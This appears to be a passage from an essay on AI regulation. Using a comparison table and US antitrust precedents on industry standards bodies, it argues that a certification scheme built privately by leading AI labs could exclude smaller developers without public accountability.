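| Anthropic's bill | Anthropic | Congress and the president | Anyone, once the text is public |
| A standards body under a law like FINRA's | The body | A federal supervisor | Anyone, during public comment |
| A standards body without a law | Its members | Its members | Anyone the members consult |
| A private agreement to slow down | The companies | The companies | Nobody outside, if they keep it secret |

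Who drafts a rule matters less than who puts it into effect. Anthropic's bill has no force unless elected representatives pass it, and they can change any part of it. They may lack the knowledge or staff to do so, and the remedy is to publish drafts early and pay for independent experts. A private agreement between companies is a more serious concern, even if its terms are better, because the companies that wrote it also put it into effect.

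American antitrust law makes a similar distinction. In 1961, in a case about railways that had campaigned together for laws against road hauliers, the Supreme Court held that competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule that hurts their rivals. In 1988 it refused to extend that protection to a maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring. A private association, whose electrical code many states and cities adopted as law, was about to approve plastic pipes. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join and vote against them, and the plastic pipes lost by 394 votes to 390. The Court held that this did not count as lobbying the government, because the association was not a legislature and some of its members had a financial interest in keeping competitors out.

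An AI standards body could do the same kind of damage without legal power. The three leading laboratories might start it as a voluntary scheme, and insurers, banks and government buyers might then ask for its certificate. A small developer that failed a test designed around the leaders' models would lose its customers, even though no public body had approved the test and no court had heard an appeal. Hassabis's proposal would be ordinary lobbying as long as he was asking Congress to create the body, but it would become overreach if the companies built it themselves and let market pressure make certification compulsory before anyone had the power to overrule them.
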